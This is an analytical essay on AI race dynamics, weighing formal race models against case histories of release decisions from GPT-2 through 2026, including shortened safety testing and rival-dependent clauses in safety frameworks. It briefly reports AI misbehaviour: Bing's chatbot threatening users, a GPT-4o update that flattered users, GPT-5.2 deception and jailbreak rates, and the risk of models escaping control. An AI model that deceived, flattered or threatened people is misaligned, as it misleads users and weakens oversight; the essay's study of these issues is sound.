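Bova and colleagues argue that firms that sign a pledge before anyone is ahead will seldom want to withdraw later. By their own formulas, this is too optimistic for a pledge of the whole prize, which full safety requires when the leads are still unknown. With d = 0.4, such a pledge leaves the winner an expected value of 0.6, so a leader would prefer to withdraw if its safety without the pledge would exceed 0.6, which happens when its lead is above 0.3. In the paper's main example, with two firms and a maximum capability of 2, a lead that large arises by chance about 72%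 of the time. The leader might accept a smaller pledge, but the original one would need legal force. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

### What the models assume about developers

The 2013 formula assumes that the leader knows the size of its lead. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and e = 0.5, but the leader believes its rival is only 0.2 behind. It chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk, although it could have stayed in front with a 20% risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the same danger from overestimating a rival, and use the race for the first nuclear bomb to illustrate how information affects such contests. American physicists feared a German project that turned out to be far behind.

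A leader that overestimates its lead can reduce the risk but lose the race. If the true lead is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a second team that knows the truth overtakes it with a level just under 0.6. The risk is about 40%, compared with 60% if the leader had known its true lead. After losing, the more careful developer has reason to assume in the next race that its rivals are closer than they look.

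None of these models requires developers to value safety for its own sake. Developers in the models avoid disaster because it would destroy the prize or end their profits. This makes sense for a catastrophe that ruins everyone, but a developer can survive many smaller accidents that mostly harm other people.

In the 2013 model, the effect of a lead on safety depends on how much an accident costs each team. Suppose an accident costs the winner only a small part of its prize, less than e, and costs the second team nothing. The second team would then rather win with no precautions than lose. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead, so s = D instead of D/e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 now leaves an 80% risk of an accident instead of 60%, and a lead of 0.4 leaves 60% instead of 20%. A larger lead still makes the leader safer, but by half as much as in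 the original model.

Even this version assumes that the leader will use any spare lead for safety, because the only downside of precautions is lost speed. Real precautions also cost money and delay revenue, so a developer that would survive an accident might keep releasing quickly even when no rival could catch up.

The models also assign leads regardless of developers' attitudes to risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those prepared to abandon safety may be the first to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If careless developers are more likely to get ahead, as unsafe players were in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, leaders could be less careful than laggards on average, even though a lead makes each developer more careful.

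The same 2026 paper suggests that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI, and that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Suppose three developers all refuse to release a model with a risk above 5%. The true risk is 6%, and they estimate it at 2%, 6% and 10%. The first developer releases the model, although it is as cautious as the others. A longer lead would not necessarily help, because a developer that believes its model is already safe has no reason to spend the lead making it safer.

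## From the withheld GPT-2 to the rush after ChatGPT, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that had given it a lead. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, and it set records on several standard tests without special training for any of them. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to limit how many did so at first.

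In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summarised a complaint from many academics that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had defended the decision to withhold the model as a smart precaution, while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt. A wish for publicity could explain the announcement, but it accounts less well for the nine months of studies and partial releases that followed.

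### Whether Microsoft's money changed the decision on GPT-2

OpenAI received its first very large investment partway through those nine months.

| Month in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases a version with 124 million parameters |
| May | It releases one with 355 million, and shares the two largest with selected partners |
| July | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
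| August | OpenAI releases a version with 774 million parameters |
| November | It releases the full model |

OpenAI called this a staged release. According to its 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the gaps between versions gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

In November, OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing the full model. People rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other developers had released larger models since August.

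Some findings favoured waiting to release the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's software for detecting the full model's text caught about 95% of it, although OpenAI had written in August that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 495 by people, so people would have written 84% of the posts it flagged. With an error rate of 0.1%, that share would fall to 9%. OpenAI released the full model without having solved the detection problem it had identified.

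Microsoft's investment probably doesn't explain why OpenAI released the model it had earlier withheld, although the release came after the investment. OpenAI had adopted staged release in May, before the investment, and already hoped to publish larger versions. The two companies were presumably negotiating by then, so the timing doesn't completely rule out an influence. The investment also gave OpenAI a reason to keep the model to itself. OpenAI (2019) planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

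I think the progress of other developers explains the release better. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Withholding a model prevents less harm once other people can build an equally good one, so OpenAI could have released GPT-2 in November without any change in its risk appetite.

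### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

Money may have had more influence on the release of the next model. OpenAI announced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in 2020 but did not let the public download it. Instead, customers sent text to the model on OpenAI's servers and paid for its replies. The Business Standard's *Bing trouble* dates the sale of access to OpenAI's language models to that year. Later in 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, as planned in 2019.

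OpenAI gave commercial and safety reasons for offering GPT-3 through a paid interface instead of as a download. It said that the fees would help pay for its research, that few other organisations could run so large a model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. Because a controlled interface is both safer than a download and much easier to charge for, GPT-3's release gives little evidence about whether a richer OpenAI had become more careful.

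### The chatbot Anthropic kept and the one OpenAI hurried out

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. In spring 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. The company later said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research rather than offer it to the public, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began deploying Claude in 2023, when "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

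Anthropic had also just raised $580 million, in April 2022. By its own account, it had a better model than any available to the public, but it held the model back. That is what one would expect if a gain lets a developer be more cautious, but there are other explanations. Anthropic was about a year old and had no consumer business, so it may have been poorly prepared for a launch. It also published its explanation after ChatGPT had become famous, when a company that had built a chatbot earlier had good reason to present the delay as a choice.

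Personal conviction may also explain these decisions. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement about GPT-2, and all three later co-founded Anthropic. The two best examples from these years of a leading developer withholding a language model therefore involve some of the same people, who might have made the same choice without a lead.

OpenAI behaved very differently in November 2022. The fullest account of its decision is a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Some OpenAI employees had been developing a "super-assistant", and managers had considered launching it in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, its next large model. In mid-November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled.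 OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* summarises a similar account, in which some employees worried about rushing out an unfinished product, while Altman wanted both to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. The two accounts may draw on the same former employees, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

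OpenAI believed that Anthropic had a chatbot, but may not have known that Anthropic had chosen to keep it for research. If Anthropic's account is right, OpenAI rushed to beat a rival that was not then racing. Overestimating a competitor in this way is a danger in race models. However, Anthropic may have been changing its mind, since it launched Claude only a few months later. The Reuters account covers only OpenAI's side of the rumours, so it remains unclear what Anthropic's leaders knew about OpenAI's plans.

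The rush to release ChatGPT on two weeks' notice probably added less risk than it might seem. ChatGPT ran on a model that OpenAI had finished training early in 2022, and OpenAI was already selling access to closely related models. Its free, simple interface was new, and it attracted more than a million users in five days. OpenAI had little time to learn how so many people would use it, but it wasn't releasing an untried level of capability.

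### What OpenAI's board was told

At least two former directors have complained about how the board learned of ChatGPT's launch. Helen Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that nobody told the board in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", South China Morning Post reported. She testified similarly in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

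Neither Toner nor Zilis is a neutral witness. Toner was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 and left when he returned. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner in 2024 that an independent review had found that product safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissal. That finding is about the board's motives in 2023, so it does not contradict Toner's description of the launch a year earlier.

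Managers may have thought the release too minor to mention to the board. Inside the company they called it a "low-key research preview" and told staff not to present it as a product launch. Even if that was the reason, the directors had no chance to weigh the release against OpenAI's mission, and a board can't restrain executives who are worried about a rival if it learns of their decisions afterwards.

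### Google recalibrates

Google had been cautious with its own chatbot technology. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors. In August 2022 the company gave consumers access to a limited version of its conversational model, LaMDA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), employees attributed the slow pace to fear of bad publicity, legal liability for wrong answers, and the loss of advertising space if one answer replaced a page of links.

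Most of these motives were about protecting Google rather than the public. An established company with a profitable search engine has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up, and one Google employee said that people felt OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for". Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's Ethical AI team until the company dismissed her, thought Google had lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. If she was right, Google would stay cautious only while delay did little harm to its business.

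After ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times reported that Google had issued a "code red" about launching AI products. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Google also proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing possible harms. Around the same time, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing AI tools, according to Fast Company Middle East.

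Developers rarely announce a change in how much risk they accept. ChatGPT's success led Google to tolerate more release risk, but Google's underlying attitude to risk may not have changed. Before ChatGPT, a public chatbot offered Google a little extra revenue and risked embarrassing the company. Afterwards, it might protect the search business that paid for nearly everything else. Google may have accepted more risk because the expected benefit was larger, while weighing the two as it had before.

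Google hastily announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Bard made a factual error in the promotional material. Google did not open Bard to the public until 21 March, and then only through a waiting list in two countries. Dating Google's decision by the announcement would therefore exaggerate how much caution it had given up.

Some of the change has other explanations. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told The Washington Post that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022, before anyone knew ChatGPT would succeed. Lemoine had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, so he isn't an ideal witness, but such a plan would make Bard look less like a reaction to ChatGPT. Technology shares were also falling, and Google had just laid off 12,000 people. In the same weeks, Fortune (2023) reported, executives of several large technology companies promised investors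 on calls that AI would play a larger role.

Google also may not have fallen behind in technology. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the models behind ChatGPT weren't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. OpenAI's advantage came from releasing models and learning from users' feedback. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who left Google to start the chatbot company Character.AI, said engagement there rose by more than 30% the first time he applied such feedback. Other researchers also left Google for start-ups, and some engineers who stayed were frustrated that it released so little. A leader that withholds its models can therefore lose users, knowledge and staff to a bolder competitor, and models of AI races usually leave out these losses.

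Meta drew the wrong lesson from ChatGPT's success. Its own chatbot, BlenderBot, had attracted little interest when it was released three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". Employees then circulated memos urging Meta to approve AI projects faster. But Meta had not been consistently careful. In November 2022 it launched Galactica, a scientific writing tool, and withdrew it after three days of criticism.

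### Microsoft's investment and Bing's failures

Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, according to The Week's *2023* (2023). The deal was a windfall for both companies. OpenAI gained money and computing power, and Microsoft, which had fallen behind in AI, secured its access to some of the best models available.

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Early users soon reported hostile and threatening replies. The chatbot called one user a "bad researcher" and told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse. Microsoft then sharply limited the length of conversations. The company had reason to expect such problems, since in 2016 it had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day because users had prompted it to write racist messages.

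Microsoft's January deal and the launch of Bing's chatbot were probably parts of one plan, as with many funding rounds. Microsoft must have started work on the product before it signed the deal, since two weeks is too short to build a chatbot into a search engine. It also had a small share of the search market, so it had few customers to lose if the chatbot was bad and many to win from Google if it was good. A company trailing its rival would have reason to take that risk even without a windfall.

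Microsoft admitted users gradually, which limited the harm and let it respond to the failures within days. But its tests had missed, or failed to prevent, behaviour that ordinary users found almost at once.

### GPT-4 waits for about six months

While OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out, it was holding back GPT-4, a stronger model it had finished training in August 2022. It released the model under the name GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer, with help from outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. It spent far less time on safety work for some later models.

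In autumn 2022, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT while it kept testing GPT-4. The company's chief executive, wealth and general attitude to risk were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 was more capable and its hazards were less familiar, though OpenAI may also have needed time to make so large a model affordable to run.

Before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and Microsoft promised the $10 billion, OpenAI had already considered releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. It released the model that month. Neither windfall seems to have hurried or delayed the release, although OpenAI might have changed its testing without changing the date.

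However, OpenAI's caution about its own launch did not stop Microsoft, its largest investor, from putting GPT-4 into a public product before March. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on an early version. Some of the testing therefore overlapped with public use, and the chatbot that sent users threats in February was running on a model OpenAI was still making safer.

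### Leaders, laggards and too few cases

Of the three predictions about windfalls, the view that developers mainly fear falling behind fits these years best. Google was far richer than OpenAI and could easily have paid for longer tests, yet it proposed a shorter review process when a competitor threatened search. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had no visible effect on when GPT-2 or GPT-4 appeared. Spare money doesn't seem to make companies much more cautious when they could lose their main business by waiting.

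The evidence about leaders is more mixed. Anthropic held back a model it considered better, but OpenAI rushed even though no rival had a comparable chatbot on the market. Altman was reacting to what he thought Anthropic might do next. Executives who expect to lose their lead within weeks may act as if they were already behind.

GPT-2 and Claude also fit more than one theory. In both cases the developer withheld a model while it was ahead and released it after others had caught up or come closer. In race models, a shrinking lead leaves less room for safety, which would explain this pattern. The companies themselves reasoned that a release does less additional harm once the public can get something similar elsewhere. Even if sincere, this reasoning can weaken every developer's restraint, because each release gives the next developer a reason to follow. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, for example,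 narrowed the gap that Anthropic gave as its reason for waiting.

These cases are not independent either. ChatGPT, Bard and Bing's chatbot appeared within about ten weeks, and each company was watching the others. If each company hurried half of its launches for reasons unrelated to its rivals, all three would hurry one time in eight, which would be mildly surprising. If a single event, such as a boom in public interest, could make them hurry together, all three might hurry half the time.

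Reporters also write more about frantic launches than about uneventful ones. Much of the evidence about ChatGPT comes from people who spoke years later, anonymously or during a lawsuit. A fair test would include forgotten releases and establish how long each company normally spent on reviews before a rival surprised it.

The stakes were also lower. Google and Meta worried mostly about embarrassment, bias and false answers, while OpenAI worried mostly about propaganda and spam. A company that accepts more risk of an embarrassing chatbot won't necessarily accept more risk of a model that can break into other companies' computers.

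## Shorter tests and commitments that depend on rivals, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. For a later model, GPT-4o, its staff ran tests for catastrophic risk in one week. OpenAI was becoming much richer during this period and also faced stronger competitors, so its releases offer some evidence about whether wealth or competition mattered more.

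### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry their tests to meet it, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework.

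A representative of the team that ran the tests said that a week was enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

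A bad result could therefore have led OpenAI to release a different model on the same date. The review of the results was a weaker part of the process. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, that the group would have little time to analyse the results. A hurried review is most likely to miss a problem that nobody expected. OpenAI denied cutting corners but promised to allow more time in future.

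Lack of money did not cause the hurry. Tech Edition's *Safety concerns continue to plague OpenAI* reported an $80 billion valuation for the company, so it could easily have paid for more evaluators. The team needed a later launch date, so more funding would have helped only if OpenAI's leaders had also delayed the launch.

Safety researchers may have been short of computing power too. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the fifth of its computing power it had promised for safety work on the most dangerous kind of AI. If the sources are right, these researchers did not get the resources they expected, even after Microsoft agreed in 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI.

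### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report drew on accounts from eight people and linked the shorter testing to competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compares this with the six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be becoming more cautious, not less.

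By then OpenAI was worth $300 billion, nearly four times as much as in the summer of 2024. But it had already cut the tests to a week for GPT-4o, so most of the drop from months to days came before this rise in value. The new money probably did not cause the short tests. It did not lead to longer ones either, though one would expect it to if developers spend spare money on caution.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. The six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 included work to make the model safer, whereas the week for GPT-4o covered only a set of tests. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it now used automated tools and tested near-final versions of its models. However, testing a near-final version can miss faults that the last stage of training introduces.

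Four days after the report, OpenAI explained its reasons more fully when it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. New methods of training models to reason had let it improve them with less training, so it could release models more often. It wanted quick tests for each model and deeper checks from time to time. It also wrote that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards.

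A developer that divides one large advance into six small releases can reasonably test each for less time, but each would still need a month to match GPT-4's six months in total. A few days would be enough only if automation made up the difference or the models were clearly harmless. OpenAI expected that its models would soon not be clearly harmless, since it wrote in the same document that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

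### Google in the lead

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top of the capability rankings in March 2025. Google released the model without a model card and left it without one for weeks, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. This counts against the idea that a lead makes a developer more careful. The missing card doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests, but outsiders had no way to check.

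Google clearly had the resources to write a model card. A better explanation is that it had prepared the release while trying to catch up. In February, its co-founder Sergey Brin had urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their efforts and to stop "building nanny products". A company that has spent two years trying to overtake a rival may keep the same habits for a while after it succeeds.

Gemini 3 put Google ahead again in November, and this time Google delayed Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, for safety evaluations before offering it to subscribers, according to *OpenAI's Code Red*. The delay probably did Google little harm, because it was already selling the ordinary Gemini 3. This fits the view that a lead makes caution easier, but the March release shows that developers with a lead are not always cautious.

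### What OpenAI could take back and what it could not

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it within days.

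OpenAI did not mention a rival or a deadline in this account. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 and expected this one to be fairly subtle, so overconfidence after a series of successful releases may explain the decision better than competition. Popularity may also have contributed, because the update used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million users a week, so OpenAI had a very large number of potential raters.

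In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, to run more safety tests. Its wealth and its rivals had changed little since it released the flattering update in April. A more obvious difference was that OpenAI could replace that update with the earlier version in about a day, but could not have recalled the open-weight model once it was released. OpenAI had also just promised to give more weight to testers' doubts, so the April mistake may have made it more careful.

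### The code red and GPT-5.2

Gemini 3 gave OpenAI reason to fear falling behind. On 1 December 2025, Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay projects such as advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI was still far ahead by one measure. It estimated that ChatGPT handled 70% of the world's AI assistant activity, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. But it had also signed deals worth $1.4 trillion, and Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, suggested that Altman feared OpenAI would be unable to pay for them if ChatGPT fell out of favour. A company with commitments this large can have more money than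 ever and still feel less secure, because it must keep growing to meet them.

The sources disagree about whether the code red brought the release forward. TMTPost cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and then chose the 9th. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red explained the date. She said the model had been in development for many months, and other executives said customers had been trying it for several weeks. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* mentions one outside tester who had access from 25 November, six days before the code red. It also cites a Wall Street Journal claim that executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

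These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI could have had a nearly finished model before the code red and then released it a week or two earlier than planned. If so, it gave up much less time than it did with GPT-4o, when it squeezed all the tests into a week.

There is little sign that the tests themselves suffered. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the day of the release, includes results for final versions of the model and results from two outside evaluators, Irregular and Apollo Research. The model did not seem more dangerous than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model for programmers, which performed about as well or better on most of the tests of hacking and AI research skills.

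The card does show that OpenAI released the model with known faults. The table gives failure rates on three of its tests.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant version gives an unsafe answer to a known trick for evading its rules | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| Thinking version answers a question about an image that is missing | 34% | 54% |
| Thinking version deceives users in ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

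OpenAI blamed some of the unsafe answers on grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. Another few weeks might have fixed the problem. But the Instant version did slightly better on this test than the version OpenAI had offered in October, and the Thinking version improved on most of the other tests. OpenAI may have accepted a little more risk to release sooner, but this isn't strong evidence of recklessness.

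### Two companies that were behind

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3.2 model in the same week as the code red and said it was slightly behind the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that V3.2's system card does not mention any safety tests before release, though DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, so users could easily remove any safeguards, but Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

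A laggard that skips safety tests fits the predictions of race models. But OpenAI also believed it was behind that week, and it published a detailed system card, so fear of falling behind cannot explain the difference between it and DeepSeek. DeepSeek faced different laws and customers, and it may report little whatever its position. Showing that its position mattered would require evidence that it reported more when it was closer to the lead.

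The same problem arises with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had published a safety framework by October 2025. The framework alone is little evidence of how fundraising affected xAI's caution. Testing times and system cards for comparable models released before and after a funding round would be much better evidence.

### How a rival's release can lower the required safeguards

DeepSeek's release matters for other developers because several had included clauses about competitors in their frameworks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, which rewrote its policy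 in 2026.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. OpenAI says that it would first confirm "rigorously" that this had happened, and it set three further conditions:

- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
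- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Google's February 2025 version was looser. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed this line in September. By then it had a model at the top of the rankings, but one edit is too little evidence to show that the lead was the reason. The newer version still lets Google reduce the security around a model if its capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

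A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so the classification can depend on what rivals' models can do. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide someone through the same attack. Read literally, the rule would classify neither model as critical, because the attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule.

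OpenAI avoids this problem when it classifies a model. It defines the High threshold for biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model can change the required safeguards but not the classification.

Under OpenAI's clause, a developer far ahead of everyone else cannot lower its safeguards, because no rival has a comparably dangerous model. It can lower them if a careless rival catches up, but not if a careful one does. A windfall for a careless rival could therefore reduce OpenAI's precautions even if OpenAI's own appetite for risk stayed the same.

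### When matching a rival adds risk

The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues say that before relying on this argument, a company must establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

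Even the first check is difficult. OpenAI said in GPT-5.2's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High anyway. A company that is unsure about its own model will struggle to assess a rival's. The check is easier for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, because anyone can download and test them.

The third check depends on how people choose between models. Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack, and each uses one model. A rival's model refuses 50% of the criminals who use it. A developer's better-known model refuses 95%, and the developer is considering lowering this to 60%, which would still make its model stricter than the rival's. The table shows how many criminals would get help.

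| Which models the criminals use | Developer refuses 95% | Developer refuses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 use the rival's | 50 | 50 |
| 70 use the rival's and 30 the developer's | 36.5 | 47 |

If every criminal knows about the weaker model and can easily switch to it, the developer's strict safeguards make no difference. If 30 of them stay with the famous model out of habit or ignorance, relaxing the safeguards helps about 29% more criminals. Williams and colleagues add a third condition, that criminals gain nothing by combining the two models, but they think this is unlikely.

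The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people, because it has its own users. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

### How small increases accumulate

Williams and colleagues also warn that standards can erode even if every company estimates the risks correctly. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% annual chance of causing a serious accident, which makes the annual chance of at least one accident 4.9%. A careless sixth company gives all five grounds to invoke their clauses, and each considers an increase of up to 0.25 percentage points in the total risk too small to matter.

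Every year, each of the five companies relaxes its safeguards enough to raise its own risk by 0.25 percentage points. After four years, each has a 2% risk, and the chance that at least one of them causes an accident has almost doubled, to 9.6%. This happens even though all 20 decisions were within the limit and nobody lied or miscalculated.

The companies could prevent this by measuring each increase from a fixed starting point and counting everyone's increases together. The first relaxation would then use up nearly all of the permitted 0.25 points, and the other 19 would break the limit. This would require companies to share their estimates or a regulator to keep a total.

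Standards can also fall suddenly when one careless company prompts many others to relax their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage, because a company that keeps the promise will never be the least careful in the industry. But it can be almost as careless as the company that is, so the least careful developer still strongly influences everyone else's safeguards.

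### The best case for a competitor clause

A competitor clause can reduce harm if strict safeguards would drive users to a more dangerous model. Suppose a developer has 100 million users. Its model causes one serious accident a year per million users with strict safeguards and 1.5 with relaxed ones, while a rival's model causes five. If the strict safeguards are so slow or refuse so many harmless requests that 20 million people move to the rival, there are 180 accidents a year, 80 among those who stay and 100 among those who leave. With relaxed safeguards, all 100 million stay and there are 150.

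If only 5 million people would leave, strict safeguards are better, with 120 accidents. The two policies result in the same number of accidents if 12.5 million would leave. A developer that relies on this defence needs a good estimate of how many users its safeguards drive away. It can measure that more easily than it can inspect a rival's safeguards, but a company afraid of losing customers has a commercial reason to overestimate the number.

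## Anthropic's new funding, new policy and restricted model, February to June 2026

The competitor clauses of 2025 let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival was careless. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a clause that instead promises extra caution when Anthropic is clearly ahead. That same month it raised $30 billion, and its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, which the company soon described as too dangerous for general release.

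| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion |
| 24 February | Version 3.0 of its safety framework takes effect, and staff get an early version of Mythos |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and offers it only to selected organisations |
| By early June | It raises about $65 billion more and, on 1 June, files confidentially for a stock-market flotation |
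| 9 June | It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | A US government order leads it to switch Fable 5 off for about 18 days |

Anthropic's revenue also more than tripled in the first quarter, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He did not expect four such quarters in a row, which would multiply revenue by about 80, but Anthropic had planned for its computing power to grow only tenfold a year. For the second quarter it projected revenue of about $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, of about $559 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*. The $65 billion round equalled about a year and a half of revenue at that rate. Despite having so much money, Anthropic probably did not have enough chips by June.

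### A promise to delay when ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the new clause in an appendix on competitors. The clause applies to a "highly capable" model, which for now means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

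A second promise covers rivals that are close but careful. Together, the two leave some situations uncovered.

| Who else has a highly capable model, or soon will | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly nobody | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
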